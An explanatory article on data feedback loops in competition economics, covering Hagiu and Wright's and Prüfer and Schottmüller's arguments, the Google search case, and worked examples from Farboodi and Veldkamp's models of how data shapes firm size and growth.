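# Data Feedback Loops and Firm Dynamics: Do More Customers Mean Better AI and Lasting Market Share?

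## What a data feedback loop is

A data feedback loop is a cycle in which customers generate data by using a firm's product, the firm uses that data to improve the product, and the improvement brings in more customers, who generate more data. Business writers call it a data flywheel or a data network effect, and some economists prefer "data-enabled learning". Competition authorities care about it because a firm that got ahead early, perhaps by luck, might stay ahead for good. AI has made this concern more pressing because machine learning turns records of past behaviour into predictions, so a company with more customers has, at least in principle, more to learn from.

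Firms have always learned from their customers. They ran surveys and focus groups and used the results in the next version of the product, months or years later. According to Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright in *Is knowledge power?*, this learning is now faster because a firm that runs its product online can improve it while people are still using it.

In a data feedback loop, a company uses data from its customers to improve its product, and the better product can attract more customers, who generate more data. For example, someone who searches for "jaguar" might skip two results about cars and click on a page about the animal. One click is weak evidence, but if thousands of people do the same, the company has good reason to move the car results down the page, which helps later searchers find the right page sooner. If searchers notice the improvement, some will switch from other search engines,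 and the company will record more clicks. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled a year earlier that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, described a longer version of this loop that includes advertising revenue. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* reproduces the passage, in which Mehta explains that better results attract users and make advertising more lucrative, which draws in advertisers, whose spending pays for distribution deals that bring in more searches.

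### The four links

The cycle depends on four things being true.

1. Customers produce data that the firm can record.
2. The data improves the product.
3. A better product wins customers.
4. The gain outlasts whatever rivals do in response.

If any one of these is weak, the loop is weak. Furniture and clothing makers may sell a great deal and learn almost nothing from it, since they rarely see what happens after the sale. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, classes their loops as naturally weak, along with those in credit scoring and venture investing, and contrasts them with Google search and Spotify, where ordinary use reveals what people like. Chatbots fall in between. When a user closes the window, the company cannot easily tell whether the answer was good or the user gave up, so chatbot makers ask for a thumbs up or down, or show two replies and ask which is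 better.

For televisions, the loop breaks at the third link. A manufacturer may have detailed data on what its customers watch and use it to recommend programmes well, yet sell no more sets, because people choose a television for its picture and size. For thermostats, the loop breaks at the fourth link. Nest made the first smart thermostat but faces strong competition from ecobee and Honeywell. Hagiu and Wright argue that this is because a thermostat needs only a little data to predict when a household wants heat, so a newcomer's product soon works about as well.

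Even when all four links hold, the loop may have only a small effect. Suppose 100 new customers provide enough data to improve the product and attract 20 more. Those 20 bring in 4, the 4 bring in about 1, and the firm ends up with roughly 125 customers instead of 100. This feedback is worth having, but it dies out. For growth to sustain itself indefinitely, every 100 new customers would have to attract at least 100 others.

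### Which data counts

User data is the record of what customers do with a product, such as their queries, clicks, ratings and edits. Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, describe it as special because it is a by-product of use, so it costs the firm nothing extra to generate, and because it stays private to the firm that collected it.

A company that trains a language model on web pages does not get more of them by having more customers, and its rivals can collect much the same pages. Data for sale is similar. VAAK, a Tokyo start-up whose software spots shoplifters, acquired 100,000 hours of shop surveillance footage to train its system. Hagiu and Wright think this gives VAAK little protection, because other start-ups can get similar footage. Any lasting advantage must come from what VAAK learns in each additional shop it serves.

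Public and purchased data can also replace user data and so break another firm's loop. This happened in speech recognition. Programs such as Dragon used to need training on each owner's voice, and they improved the longer that person used them. Then researchers trained systems on existing speech databases. The software could then understand new users with little or no training, and many companies entered the market.

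Computing power also improves AI products. Customers' payments help a firm buy it, but a newcomer with rich investors can buy it before it has any customers. When a firm's size lets it buy more chips and those chips improve its product, the firm has a feedback loop that runs through revenue and doesn't require user data.

User data collected for one purpose may not be useful for another. The start-up x.ai made software that arranged meetings by email. Its founder, Dennis Mortensen, said that Google had no usable data for this, even though it ran Gmail and Google Calendar. x.ai needed examples of people replying to a scheduling program, which nobody could have without first running one.

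### Learning across users and within one user

Across-user learning uses data from all customers to improve the product for every customer. Google Maps, for example, improves its traffic predictions with data from all its drivers, which helps even someone who has just installed it. A Nest thermostat relies mostly on within-user learning, in which a customer's data improves the product only for that customer. It records when a household turns the heating up and adjusts that household's schedule.

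Across-user learning helps a firm win new customers, whereas within-user learning helps it keep existing ones. Within-user learning does not attract newcomers, because they have no history with the firm, but it makes existing customers reluctant to leave, because a rival would have to learn about them from scratch. AI assistants that remember their users have brought within-user learning to a mass market. *The Memory Wars* (2025) treats this memory as a source of lock-in and focuses on who keeps it when a user switches. Hagiu similarly argues that the more a company's staff use a customised language model, the better it fits the company and the harder it becomes to change supplier.

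Many products learn both from each customer's own data and from the data of all their customers. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) shows that this combination gives customers a reason to care which product others will use. Customers who expect their own history to tie them to a product want the one that will be better later on, which is the one with more users. Each customer may therefore stay with the leader simply because they expect the others to stay. Hagiu and Wright think that Google search probably benefits from this, even though switching to Bing is free.

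### Three things that resemble it

Because large technology firms usually enjoy several advantages at once, people often credit data with what something else has done.

In a data feedback loop, a product improves by learning from its customers, so past customers still count. A map service that lost most of its drivers would keep what it had already learned from them, at least until the roads changed. A telephone is useful because other people have telephones, which economists call a direct network effect. This involves no learning, and your telephone would be worthless if everyone else gave theirs up. Websites built on reviews are easy to mistake for data feedback loops, but people who read TripAdvisor get value directly from other travellers, and would do so even if the company never analysed anything.

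Hagiu and Wright argue in *Data-enabled learning* that data feedback loops are weaker than network effects. A challenger to a telephone network can catch up only by getting customers, while a challenger to a data-rich firm can also buy data or write a better algorithm. The gains from data often run out after a fairly small number of customers. Users rarely think about how much a product will improve as others join, so their expectations do less to keep them from switching. The firm must also keep cleaning its data and improving its algorithms, whereas a network of buyers and sellers can stay useful with very little work from its owner.

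Economists have studied learning by doing in aircraft manufacturing, where each plane costs less to build than the one before because the workforce has had more practice. Learning by doing lowers a firm's costs, whereas a data feedback loop, in Hagiu and Wright's account, raises what customers are willing to pay. Prüfer and Schottmüller describe the loop slightly differently, as making further improvements in quality cheaper, and they give two reasons why a lead from data should last longer than a lead from practice. First, a rival aircraft maker can gain much of the leader's know-how by hiring its best engineers, but hiring a search company's engineers doesn't give a rival the company's search logs. Second, the savings from practice run out as the leader's costs approach their floor, so a smaller firm that keeps selling will eventually match those costs and compete on equal terms.

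The spreading of fixed costs is the simplest of the three and, in AI, probably the easiest to mistake for a data advantage. A company pays a large sum once to develop a model and can then serve additional users cheaply, so its cost per user falls as it grows. This would be true even if the company kept no data from its users. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) lists this feature of AI separately from its improvement through use and feedback, and *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization* (Varian, 2017), written from inside Google, also discusses returns to scale separately from learning by doing. The distinction matters because making a leader share its data might help rivals if the data is what keeps it ahead, but would do nothing about a lead that rests on fixed costs.

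### Two forces that pull against each other

A search company learns much more about which result belongs at the top from the first thousand clicks on a query than from the next thousand, which mostly confirm what it has learned. Each further unit of data improves the product by less than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns. On its own, this effect favours small firms, because they have the most left to learn.

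But a large firm applies every improvement to more sales. If one more record makes a product worth a penny more to each customer, that is worth ten dollars to a firm with a thousand customers and ten thousand dollars to a firm with a million. So a large firm may gain more from a small improvement than a small firm does from a large one.

Whether one more record becomes more or less valuable as a firm grows depends on how quickly the improvements shrink. If a firm's data grows in step with its sales and the firm doubles in size, it has twice as many sales to which it can apply each improvement. One more record is therefore worth more to the firm than before if the improvement per sale falls by less than half, and worth less if it falls by more than half. When the firm is estimating a simple average, such as the usual time to drive a stretch of road, the improvement falls by more than half.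 Each time the number of observations doubles, the gain in accuracy from one more (measured by the expected squared error) drops to a quarter, so with twice the sales, the record is worth half as much as before.

*Structural Dissolution* (2026) rejects diminishing returns, arguing that data in a feedback loop has increasing returns because each additional unit improves the model in all its future interactions. This explains why large sales are an advantage, but not how much each unit improves the model. If the improvements shrink fast enough, applying them to more interactions will not make up for it.

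Diminishing returns in accuracy don't always mean diminishing returns in value. Mobileye, for example, makes driver-assistance systems to prevent collisions. A moderate number of test miles might get such a system to 90% accuracy, while reaching 99% might take vastly more. Because lives are at stake, the last few points are worth far more than the first ninety, so a firm with a huge number of miles may have an advantage that the accuracy curve doesn't show. For film recommendations, where an odd suggestion does little harm, the accuracy curve is probably a fair guide to value.

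### Monopoly, or a much overrated advantage

Prüfer and Schottmüller present a strong version of the concern about data feedback loops. In their model of two competing firms, almost any initial difference in quality eventually tips the market, so that one firm dominates and its rival never again wins more than a negligible share. The weaker firm stops investing because the leader can match any improvement at lower cost, and the leader then has little reason to invest either. A dominant firm may also use its data to tip a neighbouring market. They propose requiring competitors to share user data, which removes the mechanism behind the tipping.

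Hagiu and Wright argued in *Harvard Business Review* in 2020 that it is "usually wrong" to think, as many executives do, that more customers mean more data, a better product and eventually the defeat of all competitors (quoted in Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge*). In their view, a data advantage lasts only if the data adds a lot of value, stays relevant, has no good substitute and leads to improvements that rivals cannot easily copy. They add that a firm with less data but more still to learn from it can offer customers a better deal today and may overtake the leader by doing so.

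Much of the disagreement depends on whether quality has a ceiling. Prüfer and Schottmüller assume it doesn't, and they acknowledge that if it did, the smaller firm would catch up once the leader got close to the ceiling. Thermostat quality clearly has a ceiling, but it is much harder to say whether search engines and language models have one within any range that matters commercially.

American judges are now hearing a version of the same dispute in Google's appeal. The Justice Department (2026) argues that Google paid over $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and devices, which deprived its rivals of the data they needed to improve. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Brief of Law & Economics Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports Google, argues that users prefer Google and that Microsoft chose to hold back investment in mobile search. The *Brief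 of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026) backs the government but doubts that the data sharing the trial court ordered will achieve much while Google can still outbid everyone for default positions, since a rival with better data still has to reach users.

Hardly anyone disputes that people who use online products leave data behind, so most of the research concerns the other three links.

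| Kind of evidence | Link it tests |
|---|---|
| Experiments that change how much user data a product has | Data improves the product |
| Usage logs | Data improves the product, and how soon the gains shrink |
| A field experiment with users of Google and Bing | A better product wins customers |
| Company statistics on data and growth | Several links at once, without separating them |
| Language models trained on users' data | Data improves the product |
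| Market shares in AI since ChatGPT | The gain outlasts rivals' responses |

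## The 2019 model: how data changes the size of firms

Diminishing returns favour small firms, while a large number of sales favours big ones. *Big Data and Firm Dynamics* (Farboodi, Mihet and colleagues, 2019) uses a model to work out which force is stronger. In the model, firms collect data as they sell, use it to improve their products, and take this into account when deciding how much to produce. Data makes the large firms larger, but a small firm that collects data more efficiently can overtake them if it can finance a period of losses.

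### Guessing the best technique

The industry in the model has so many firms that none can move the market price. Each firm rents capital, such as machines, shops or servers, to make goods. Output rises with capital, but less than proportionally. In both of the paper's simulations, a firm needs four times as much capital to double its output.

Goods also differ in quality, which depends on how close the firm's technique is to the best one. There is one best technique in each period, and the firm must choose its own without knowing it. "Technique" can stand for almost any business decision. *Data and the Aggregate Economy* (Veldkamp and Chung, 2024) gives the example of a company deciding whether its customers will value blue or purple shoes more. Quality falls with the square of the firm's error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss of quality. Even a very well-informed firm makes some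 error, because part of it is bad luck that no data could have predicted.

The best technique also changes over time, so a firm never finishes learning. Customers who wanted blue last year may want purple this year. A number called persistence sets how much of last period's best technique carries over into the current one. Last period's answer is a good starting point for this period's guess when persistence is close to 1, and almost useless when it is close to 0.

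Data is a by-product of production. In each period, a firm has z data points for every unit it produced in the previous period, where z is the firm's data-savviness. Veldkamp and Chung's example of a high z is a simple mobile app that harvests all the data on its users' phones. A company that does not track its transactions has a z at or near zero. Each data point gives the firm a noisy reading of the best technique.

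In the model, a firm can sell as much as it wants at the going price, and a product of twice the quality fetches twice the price. Farboodi and colleagues therefore assume the third link in the loop, that a better product wins customers, and work out what follows. Customers notice every improvement and never stay with a worse product out of habit.

### What each data point is worth

The usual measure of a forecast's inaccuracy is its variance, the average squared error. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a better forecast has higher precision. Firms in the model update their forecasts by Bayes' law, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence. Because all the randomness follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, every data point adds the same amount of precision.

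Quality, however, depends on the variance. Raising precision from 1 to 2 cuts the variance from 1 to 0.5, but raising it from 10 to 11 cuts the variance only from 0.1 to about 0.09. Diminishing returns therefore follow from the arithmetic of forecasting, so Farboodi and colleagues did not need to assume them separately.

In the model, a firm's variance changes from one period to the next in two steps:

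m = ρ² / (1/v + 1/U) + D

v′ = 1 / (1/m + n/E)

Here v is last period's variance and v′ is this period's. The firm starts with its old precision, 1/v, and adds 1/U for what it learned from seeing how last period's product turned out, where U is the variance of the luck that no data can predict. The target technique then changes, because only part of the old one carries over, as set by the persistence ρ, and a new shock with variance D is added. The result, m, is the variance the firm would have if it collected no new data. Finally, the firm adds its n new data points, each with noise of variance E.

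In the paper's first simulation, persistence is 0.5 and U, D and E are all 1. The ceiling on quality is 3, from which luck takes away 1 and the firm's own forecast variance takes away the rest. Suppose a firm's variance last period was 1. Then m is 0.25/2 + 1, or 1.125, and the firm's position this period depends on how much data it has:

| Data points | Forecast variance | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
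| 0 | 1.125 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.529 | 1.471 |
| 4 | 0.205 | 1.795 |
| 16 | 0.059 | 1.941 |

The first data point adds about 0.6 to quality. The next three together add about 0.3, and the twelve after that add 0.15. Expected quality can never pass 2, however much data the firm has.

### Why a larger firm gains more from the same improvement

Revenue in the model is price times quality times the number of goods, so a better forecast is worth more to a firm that sells more. At a price of 1, going from 4 data points to 16 adds about 1.5 to the revenue of a firm that makes 10 goods and about 15 to that of a firm that makes 100. This gives information returns to scale. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026) point out in *A Model of the Data Economy*, their fuller successor to the 2019 model, that economists have known this since Robert Wilson's work in 1975.

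The improvement also gives a firm a reason to grow, since it now earns more on each good, and growth brings in more data. This example keeps the values above and takes a price of 1 and a capital rent of 0.2 a unit from the paper's first simulation. A firm that considers only current profit then produces 2.5 times its expected quality. If it starts with a variance of 1, its quality is 1 and its output is 2.5. If its data-savviness is also 1, those 2.5 goods yield 2.5 data points, which cut its variance to 0.295 and raise its output to 4.26. With more data, output rises to 4.52 in the next period and 4.54 in the one after, then settles just below 4.55.

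Better data nearly doubles the firm's output through the feedback loop, but most of the increase comes in the first round, because by the second the firm is already close to the quality ceiling. A firm with unlimited data would make 5 goods.

The example also overstates the effect of data on firm size because it holds the price fixed. If one small firm improves, the market price barely changes, and the firm ends up with more than four times the capital it would have without data. If every firm improves at once, the industry produces more and better goods, and the price falls. Under the same equations, in an industry of identical firms with the paper's demand curve, the price falls from about 0.77 to 0.43 and each firm's capital grows by a little under half.

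### Producing in order to learn

Firms in the model look ahead, so they produce more than the amount that would maximise this period's profit. The extra production generates data they can use next period. Farboodi and colleagues call this active experimentation.

It shows up in the condition that decides how much capital a firm rents. Rearranged slightly, it reads:

r = α k^(α−1) × [ P × quality + β z (v′)² P′ (k′)^α / E ]

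The left side is r, the rent on one more unit of capital. On the right side, α k^(α−1) is the number of extra goods that unit makes. Here k is the firm's capital, and α, set to 0.5 in the simulations, determines how fast output rises with capital. The square bracket is the value of each extra good, and P × quality is the money the good sells for today. If the bracket contained only that term, this would be the ordinary rule for any firm, under which it rents capital until the last unit earns just enough to cover its rent.

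The rest of the bracket is the value of the data that comes with the good. One more good yields z data points. Each adds 1/E to the firm's precision, which raises next period's quality by (v′)²/E. The firm earns this improvement on all (k′)^α goods it makes next period, at a price of P′. Because that money arrives later, the firm multiplies it by a discount factor β of 0.98.

In the example above, a firm that takes account of this produces 4.92 goods instead of 4.55 and rents about 17% more capital. The effect is noticeable but much smaller than that of better quality. The printed condition includes only the next period's gain, while the paper's formula for the value of data also includes gains in later periods. With these numbers the difference is at most one or two per cent, because a firm loses most of what it knows from one period to the next.

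### Switching data on for American firms

In one of two numerical experiments with the model, Farboodi and colleagues examined how data changes the size of firms. They started with an economy that has no data (z = 0) and matched it to the United States using the Longitudinal Business Database, a census of American employers that sorts firms into twelve size classes, from those with 1 to 4 workers to those with 10,000 or more. Some firms make better products than others for reasons unrelated to data, so each class in the model has its own quality level. The researchers chose the twelve levels so that each firm's capital matched the average size of real firms in its class in 2016. Then they changed z from 0 to 1 for every firm and calculated where the industry would settle.

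In the model, the new economy has more large firms, and the very largest grow substantially. Diminishing returns work against this, but the effect of scale is stronger.

The chart of this result uses "market share" to mean the share of firms, not the share of sales. In the size data that Farboodi and colleagues list in their online appendix, firms with 1 to 4 workers make up 56% of the total. Firms with 10,000 or more make up 0.027%, but they average about 25,400 workers each and employ roughly 28% of all workers in the table. A small bump at the right-hand end of the chart can therefore represent a lot of economic activity, and the chart does not show how much of the industry's sales the largest firms take before or after the switch.

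In the model's equations, data widens the quality gap between the smallest firms and large ones, but it does almost nothing to separate a firm of 1,400 workers from one of 25,000. At firms' starting sizes, and excluding the quality level specific to each class, every firm has an expected quality of 0.87 without data. With data, the average firm in the smallest class reaches 1.58, because it makes so little that it collects only one or two data points a period. The average firm reaches 1.97 in the class with 1,000 to 2,499 workers and 1.99 in the top class, both near the ceiling.

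Experimentation follows a similar pattern. Large firms experiment more in absolute terms, which Farboodi and colleagues give as one reason they grow, but experimentation shrinks quickly relative to the rest of output as firms get larger. At the starting sizes, the data from an extra good adds about 16% to the good's value for the average firm in the smallest size class and about 0.3% for the average firm in the largest. As with any simple average, the gain in accuracy from one more record shrinks faster than output grows.

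### Newcomers that collect more data

A second experiment starts with an industry of identical old firms that have settled at a steady size. New firms then enter with almost no capital and no data, but with a higher z. In the online appendix, the old firms collect 1 data point per unit of output and the new firms collect 1.5.

At first, the entrants don't know what customers want. Their forecast variance is 1.49, compared with 0.45 for the old firms, so their goods are worth almost nothing. If they cared only about current profit, they would barely produce at all. Instead, they produce at a loss to collect data, which they use to make better goods, expand, and collect more data.

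| | Old firms before entry | Old firms at the end | New firms at the start | New firms at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital per firm | 8.17 | 6.95 | 0.01 | 8.64 |
| Forecast variance | 0.45 | 0.48 | 1.49 | 0.33 |

The old firms lose market value as soon as the entrants appear, before the entrants make good products, because investors expect lower profits. The old firms also cut their investment and produce less, so they collect less data and their forecasts get slightly worse. Customers are worse off for a while too. Because old firms make less and new firms make poor goods, the industry's quality-adjusted output falls at first and the price rises. By the end, output is about 13% higher than before entry.

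The old firms all stay in business, however. Each keeps about 85% of its capital, and each new firm ends up only about a quarter larger than an old one, even though it collects 50% more data from each good. The totals in the appendix imply roughly one new firm for every five old ones, so new firms together end up supplying about a fifth of the industry's output.

### Speed and money

How soon the newcomers overtake depends on the gap in z and on how fast the best technique changes. A firm with a higher z gets more data from each sale, so it needs fewer sales to learn the same amount. Old firms have a head start only to the extent that their old data still helps, and the size of that head start can be calculated from the variance equation. Suppose one firm knew last period's best technique perfectly and another knew only how its own last product turned out. With persistence at 0.5 and the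 other variances at 1, they begin the new period with variances of 1 and 1.25, a small difference. With persistence at 0.99, the value in the entry experiment, they begin with 1 and 1.98.

An early lead in data should last longer in a slow-changing business. A company that has learned where people live can use that for years, but knowing which colour sold last summer gives it only a short-lived advantage, and a newcomer that collects data faster can soon pass it. Newcomers overtake even in Farboodi and colleagues' entry experiment, which uses the slow-changing case.

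Small data-savvy firms need financing because they lose money before they make a profit. According to the paper's abstract, they can overtake larger firms "provided they can finance their initial money-losing growth", but the simulation assumes that they can. In the model, a firm can always borrow to cover losses that it expects to earn back later. Real newcomers have to persuade investors, who can't know in advance whether the data will make the firm profitable, so a firm that could beat the incumbents on data may never get the funding to do so. In the later model by Farboodi and Veldkamp, some firms stay small for a long time because they lack data.

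Farboodi and Veldkamp compare the losses of such a firm with Amazon's, which reached $2.8 billion before the company turned a large profit. The comparison is loose because Amazon was also paying for warehouses, delivery and low prices, and its losses would look much the same if it had learned nothing from its customers.

### Why no firm takes over

This model does not lead to a monopoly. A growing firm needs four times the capital to double its output, and its quality can't rise above the ceiling, so eventually another unit of capital costs more than it brings in. If many firms improve together, the price falls, which offsets part of their gains. Prüfer and Schottmüller's two-firm model, in which the market does tip toward one firm, has no ceiling on quality.

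Part of the difference is that firms in Farboodi and colleagues' model take the price as given and ignore their rivals. An incumbent can't cut its price to keep a newcomer short of customers and data, pay for the default position on a phone, or buy the newcomer. Farboodi and colleagues list strategic behaviour as a feature to add, and say that market structure and data would surely interact. Without it, the model is a poor guide to search engines or AI assistants, where a few companies watch each other closely. It better suits industries such as retail or restaurants, where it predicts a wider spread of firm sizes and no single winner.

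### Round numbers

The results are also only illustrative. Farboodi and colleagues chose mostly round values that gave sensible outcomes, and they say that precise statements would need a more careful calibration. The most important choice is setting z to 1, a value nobody has measured. It means that a unit of output yields exactly one data point, and that the noise in a data point is as large as the variation in the best technique.

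If z were 0.01, the average firm in the smallest class would collect almost no useful data and gain almost nothing. The average firm with 1,000 to 2,499 workers would reach an expected quality of 1.22, and the average firm in the largest class 1.60. The wide gap would then be between large and very large firms, whereas with z at 1 it is between small firms and the rest. Data favors larger firms in both cases, but which of them pull ahead depends on the value of z, which the authors picked for convenience.

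Company records give some support to one part of the mechanism. *The Macroeconomics of Data* (Asriyan and Kohlhas, 2025) reports that larger American firms forecast their own revenue more accurately than smaller ones did between 2002 and 2022. However, a large firm may forecast well because it can afford more analysts, whether or not its sales give it better data.

Firms in the 2019 model also can't trade data, and the authors note that buying it could change how much size helps a firm. A newcomer could shorten its loss-making period by buying other firms' data. The 2026 paper adds a market for data but leaves its effect on the spread of firm sizes, and competition among a few firms, to future work.

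It also keeps each firm's data-savviness fixed, as the 2019 model does, and this may be the most important simplification for the question of lasting market share. The newcomers in the entry experiment win because they have a higher z and the old firms cannot raise theirs. Farboodi and Veldkamp point out that if firms could pay for a higher z, large firms would gain more from it, because they have more transactions to learn from, and would pull further ahead of small ones. An incumbent that can buy better data technology when a data-savvy rival enters is much harder to overtake than the ones in the simulation.

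## The model of the data economy: slow starts, ageing data and limits to growth

How long a data lead lasts depends partly on how quickly old data stops being useful. In Veldkamp and colleagues' 2019 model, ageing appears only in the equation that updates a firm's forecast, and firms cannot trade data. In the June 2026 version of *A Model of the Data Economy*, Farboodi and Veldkamp turn this ageing into a depreciation rate, add a market for data, and use the result to estimate what data is worth to the American economy. As in the earlier model, many small firms take prices as given and aim at a best technique that keeps changing. In this version, a newcomer may start very slowly, a leader must keep collecting data just to stay where it is, and data alone cannot keep an economy growing.

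### A firm's data in one number

In the model, a firm's data affect its value only through a single number, the stock of knowledge, written Ω, which is the precision of the firm's forecast of the best technique. The firm uses the content of its data to choose a technique, such as making blue shoes or purple ones, and Ω determines how far wrong that choice will be on average. Two firms with the same Ω and the same data-savviness have the same expected quality and the same value, even if one learned that customers like blue and the other that they like purple.

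The 2019 paper already sketched this idea. Farboodi and Veldkamp use it to measure the value of data as the amount a firm's worth rises when Ω rises.

The stock changes from one period to the next like this:

Ω′ = 1 / (ρ²/Ω + σ²) + (n + d) / E

The first term is what remains of the old stock after the best technique has moved, where ρ is persistence and σ² (D in the equations for the 2019 model) is the variance of the shock to the technique. The second term is new data. The firm gets n data points from its own sales and buys d more, and E is the variance of the noise in each data point.

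### How fast data ages

To find the depreciation rate, suppose a firm collects nothing for one period. Its forecast of today's best technique has a variance of 1/Ω. Tomorrow's technique is ρ times today's, measured from its long-run average, plus a shock. Multiplying something by ρ multiplies its variance by ρ², so the firm's forecast of tomorrow's technique has a variance of ρ²/Ω + σ². One divided by this is the new precision, which simplifies to Ω / (ρ² + σ²Ω). The firm therefore keeps a fraction 1/(ρ² + σ²Ω) of its stock and loses the rest:

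depreciation rate = 1 − 1/(ρ² + σ²Ω)

Farboodi and Veldkamp set ρ to 0.98 and σ² to 0.0026. With those values, two illustrative firms lose the following in a period:

| Stock of knowledge | Share lost | Amount lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 4 |
| 200 | 32% | 65 |

Economists usually assume that machines lose the same fraction of their value each year, however many a firm owns. Data loses a larger fraction as a firm's stock of it grows, because an unforeseen change does more damage to a precise forecast than to a vague one. A firm with four times as much data as another therefore needs about sixteen times as much new data each period to keep its stock constant.

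If both firms stopped collecting data, the leader's stock would fall from 200 to about 40 in ten periods, and its rival's from 50 to about 28. A lead of four to one would shrink to about 1.4 to one. A data leader keeps its position only while its sales bring in enough new data. This is easier for the leader than for a small rival because the leader sells more.

The formula gives a higher rate when persistence is higher, even though old data should be more useful in a business that changes slowly. This happens because, when persistence is low, the best technique keeps returning to its long-run average. The firm knows that average without any data, so its forecast stays fairly good after its old data has become useless. A better guide to how long a lead lasts is how much of one extra unit of precision survives into the next period. From the same equations, this is ρ²/(ρ² + σ²Ω)², which is about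 0.81 for the firm with 50, about 0.44 for the firm with 200, and zero when persistence is zero.

The values of ρ and σ² come from a series for American productivity, on the reasoning that changes in technique are largely technological. But national productivity changes more slowly than the revenues of single firms. *The Missing Value of Data* (Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp, 2026) applies the same depreciation formula to the revenues of individual public companies and finds a persistence of 0.815 and much larger shocks than in the national series. Fernald (2026), in *Comment on “The Missing Value of Data”*, points out that these estimates imply that data depreciates by 75–80% a year, so firms use up most of it within the year they collect it. At that rate, a data lead would be mostly gone after a year without new data.

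Neither estimate measures how quickly clicks or ratings go out of date. Farboodi and Veldkamp expect the rate to vary widely, and give the flow of orders in a stock market as an example of data that ages fast.

### Buying data

Several firms can use the same records at once, so if firms lost nothing by selling data, every firm in the model would sell all of its data to all the others. Farboodi and Veldkamp therefore assume that each time a firm sells knowledge, it loses a fraction of what it sells. The loss can stand for market power the seller gives up, for privacy rules or for the cost of making the deal. In the appendix to the 2024 version of their paper, they show that when some firms are more data-savvy than others, the data-savvy firms sell and the others buy.

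A market like this weakens a leader's advantage, because a firm that collects little data can buy what it lacks. This takes time, since the firm has to install new computer systems, hire people with different skills and teach its managers to use the results. The model includes a cost for these changes because otherwise a firm would buy all the data it wanted at once.

The market for data in the model also rests on two assumptions that may not hold where people worry most about data. First, all firms aim at the same best technique, so one firm's records help another. If each firm had its own target, they would have no reason to trade data. Second, every firm is too small to care who buys its data, whereas a search company would care a great deal if a rival bought its click logs.

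Veldkamp and Chung note that data is in some ways easier to sell than ideas, because a seller can describe a dataset in detail without giving away what it shows. But data also leaks less than ideas, and they suggest this may be one reason smaller American firms have found it harder to learn from the largest ones.

### Slow starts

A firm with little data makes poor goods, so it produces little and collects little data. The table below shows how such a firm develops, using the model's equations and numbers chosen to make the pattern clear. Persistence is 0.98 and σ² is 0.1. Quality is 1.05 minus the forecast variance, the price is 1, the rent on capital is 0.4, and the exponent α, which sets how fast output rises with capital, is 0.4. The data from each good adds 0.5 to the firm's stock. The firm considers only current profit and buys no data.

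| Period | Stock of knowledge | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 1.11 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 1.26 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 1.47 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.70 | 0.60 |
| 15 | 2.09 | 0.69 |
| Long run | 2.27 | 0.72 |

The firm's stock of knowledge grows by only 0.03 in the first two periods, but by 0.23 between the eighth and the tenth. Growth then slows because each further unit of knowledge improves quality less and a larger stock loses more each period. The stock therefore follows an S-shaped curve over time.

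If each good adds 0.3 to the stock instead of 0.5, the same firm cannot replace what it loses. Its goods get worse, and by period 3 it produces nothing. A firm that starts with a stock of 1.10 instead of 1.00 survives, and its stock grows to about 1.58 and levels off. The first firm could also survive if it bought enough data to add about 0.07 to its stock, or if it made more goods than current profit justified.

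Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that a lone newcomer's growth first speeds up and then slows down if certain conditions hold. Returns to capital must diminish quickly enough (α below 0.5), and demand must be strong enough for better quality to raise production a lot. The cost of adjusting to new data must be small, and the value of extra knowledge must not fall too steeply as the firm learns. The 2019 simulations set α at 0.5, which narrowly fails the first condition, while the 2026 calibration uses 0.4.

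Farboodi and Veldkamp call the slow phase a trap, but they prove only that growth starts slowly. A firm stays small for good only if it collects less data than it loses, as in the second example. When data could resolve a great deal of uncertainty, there is no slow phase, because diminishing returns outweigh the feedback loop from the beginning and a newcomer grows fastest at the start. The paper does not estimate which industries belong to which case.

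Starting late is also harder than starting at the same time as other firms. When every firm lacks data, good products are scarce and expensive, so each firm has a strong reason to produce, and production generates data. A latecomer enters a market where others already make good products and the price has fallen, so it earns less per unit while it builds up data.

In an extension of the model, products have several attributes, and a firm learns most about the ones its own goods emphasise. For example, a shoe company that sells mainly to runners learns mainly about runners. A leader with far more data overall may therefore know little about some part of the market, and a newcomer could build a lead there by specialising.

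If growth is S-shaped, firms shouldn't stay mid-sized for long. Some will be stuck small with little data, while others will have passed through the fast phase of growth and become large. Farboodi and Veldkamp offer this as one possible reason firms differ so much in size, but they leave it to future work to measure how much of the difference data explains.

### Early losses and free goods

Suppose a firm without data makes goods so badly matched to customers that their expected quality is below zero. Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that this firm cannot make a profit in any period unless it has made a loss in an earlier one. It has to buy data before it has anything good to sell, sell bad products to get data, or do both.

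A young firm's accounts understate its value because accounting rules count data it has bought as an asset, but not data it has collected itself. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's simulation of such a firm, book value falls from about 85% of market value to 70%. This understatement gives investors some reason to tolerate early losses.

A firm may also give its product away. If an app costs five cents per user to run and the data from each user sells for eight cents, the company makes three cents per user. Farboodi and Veldkamp call this barter, because customers exchange their data for the product. A price of zero is a special case, but they argue that every sale involves some barter, since a firm that gains data from a sale can charge a little less.

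### Why data alone can't sustain growth

In the long run, diminishing returns to data dominate. Farboodi and Veldkamp show that data could keep an economy growing only if perfect forecasts made unlimited output possible and nothing that matters to production were truly random.

Both conditions are hard to believe. A shoe company that knew exactly what everyone wanted next year would waste less and sell more, but it would still have a limited number of factories. And some events are unpredictable however much data firms collect. Copying data doesn't remove the limit either, because it helps more firms forecast well, but no firm can do better than a perfect forecast. The model doesn't show how soon a real product gets close to its limit, so researchers have to learn that from usage logs.

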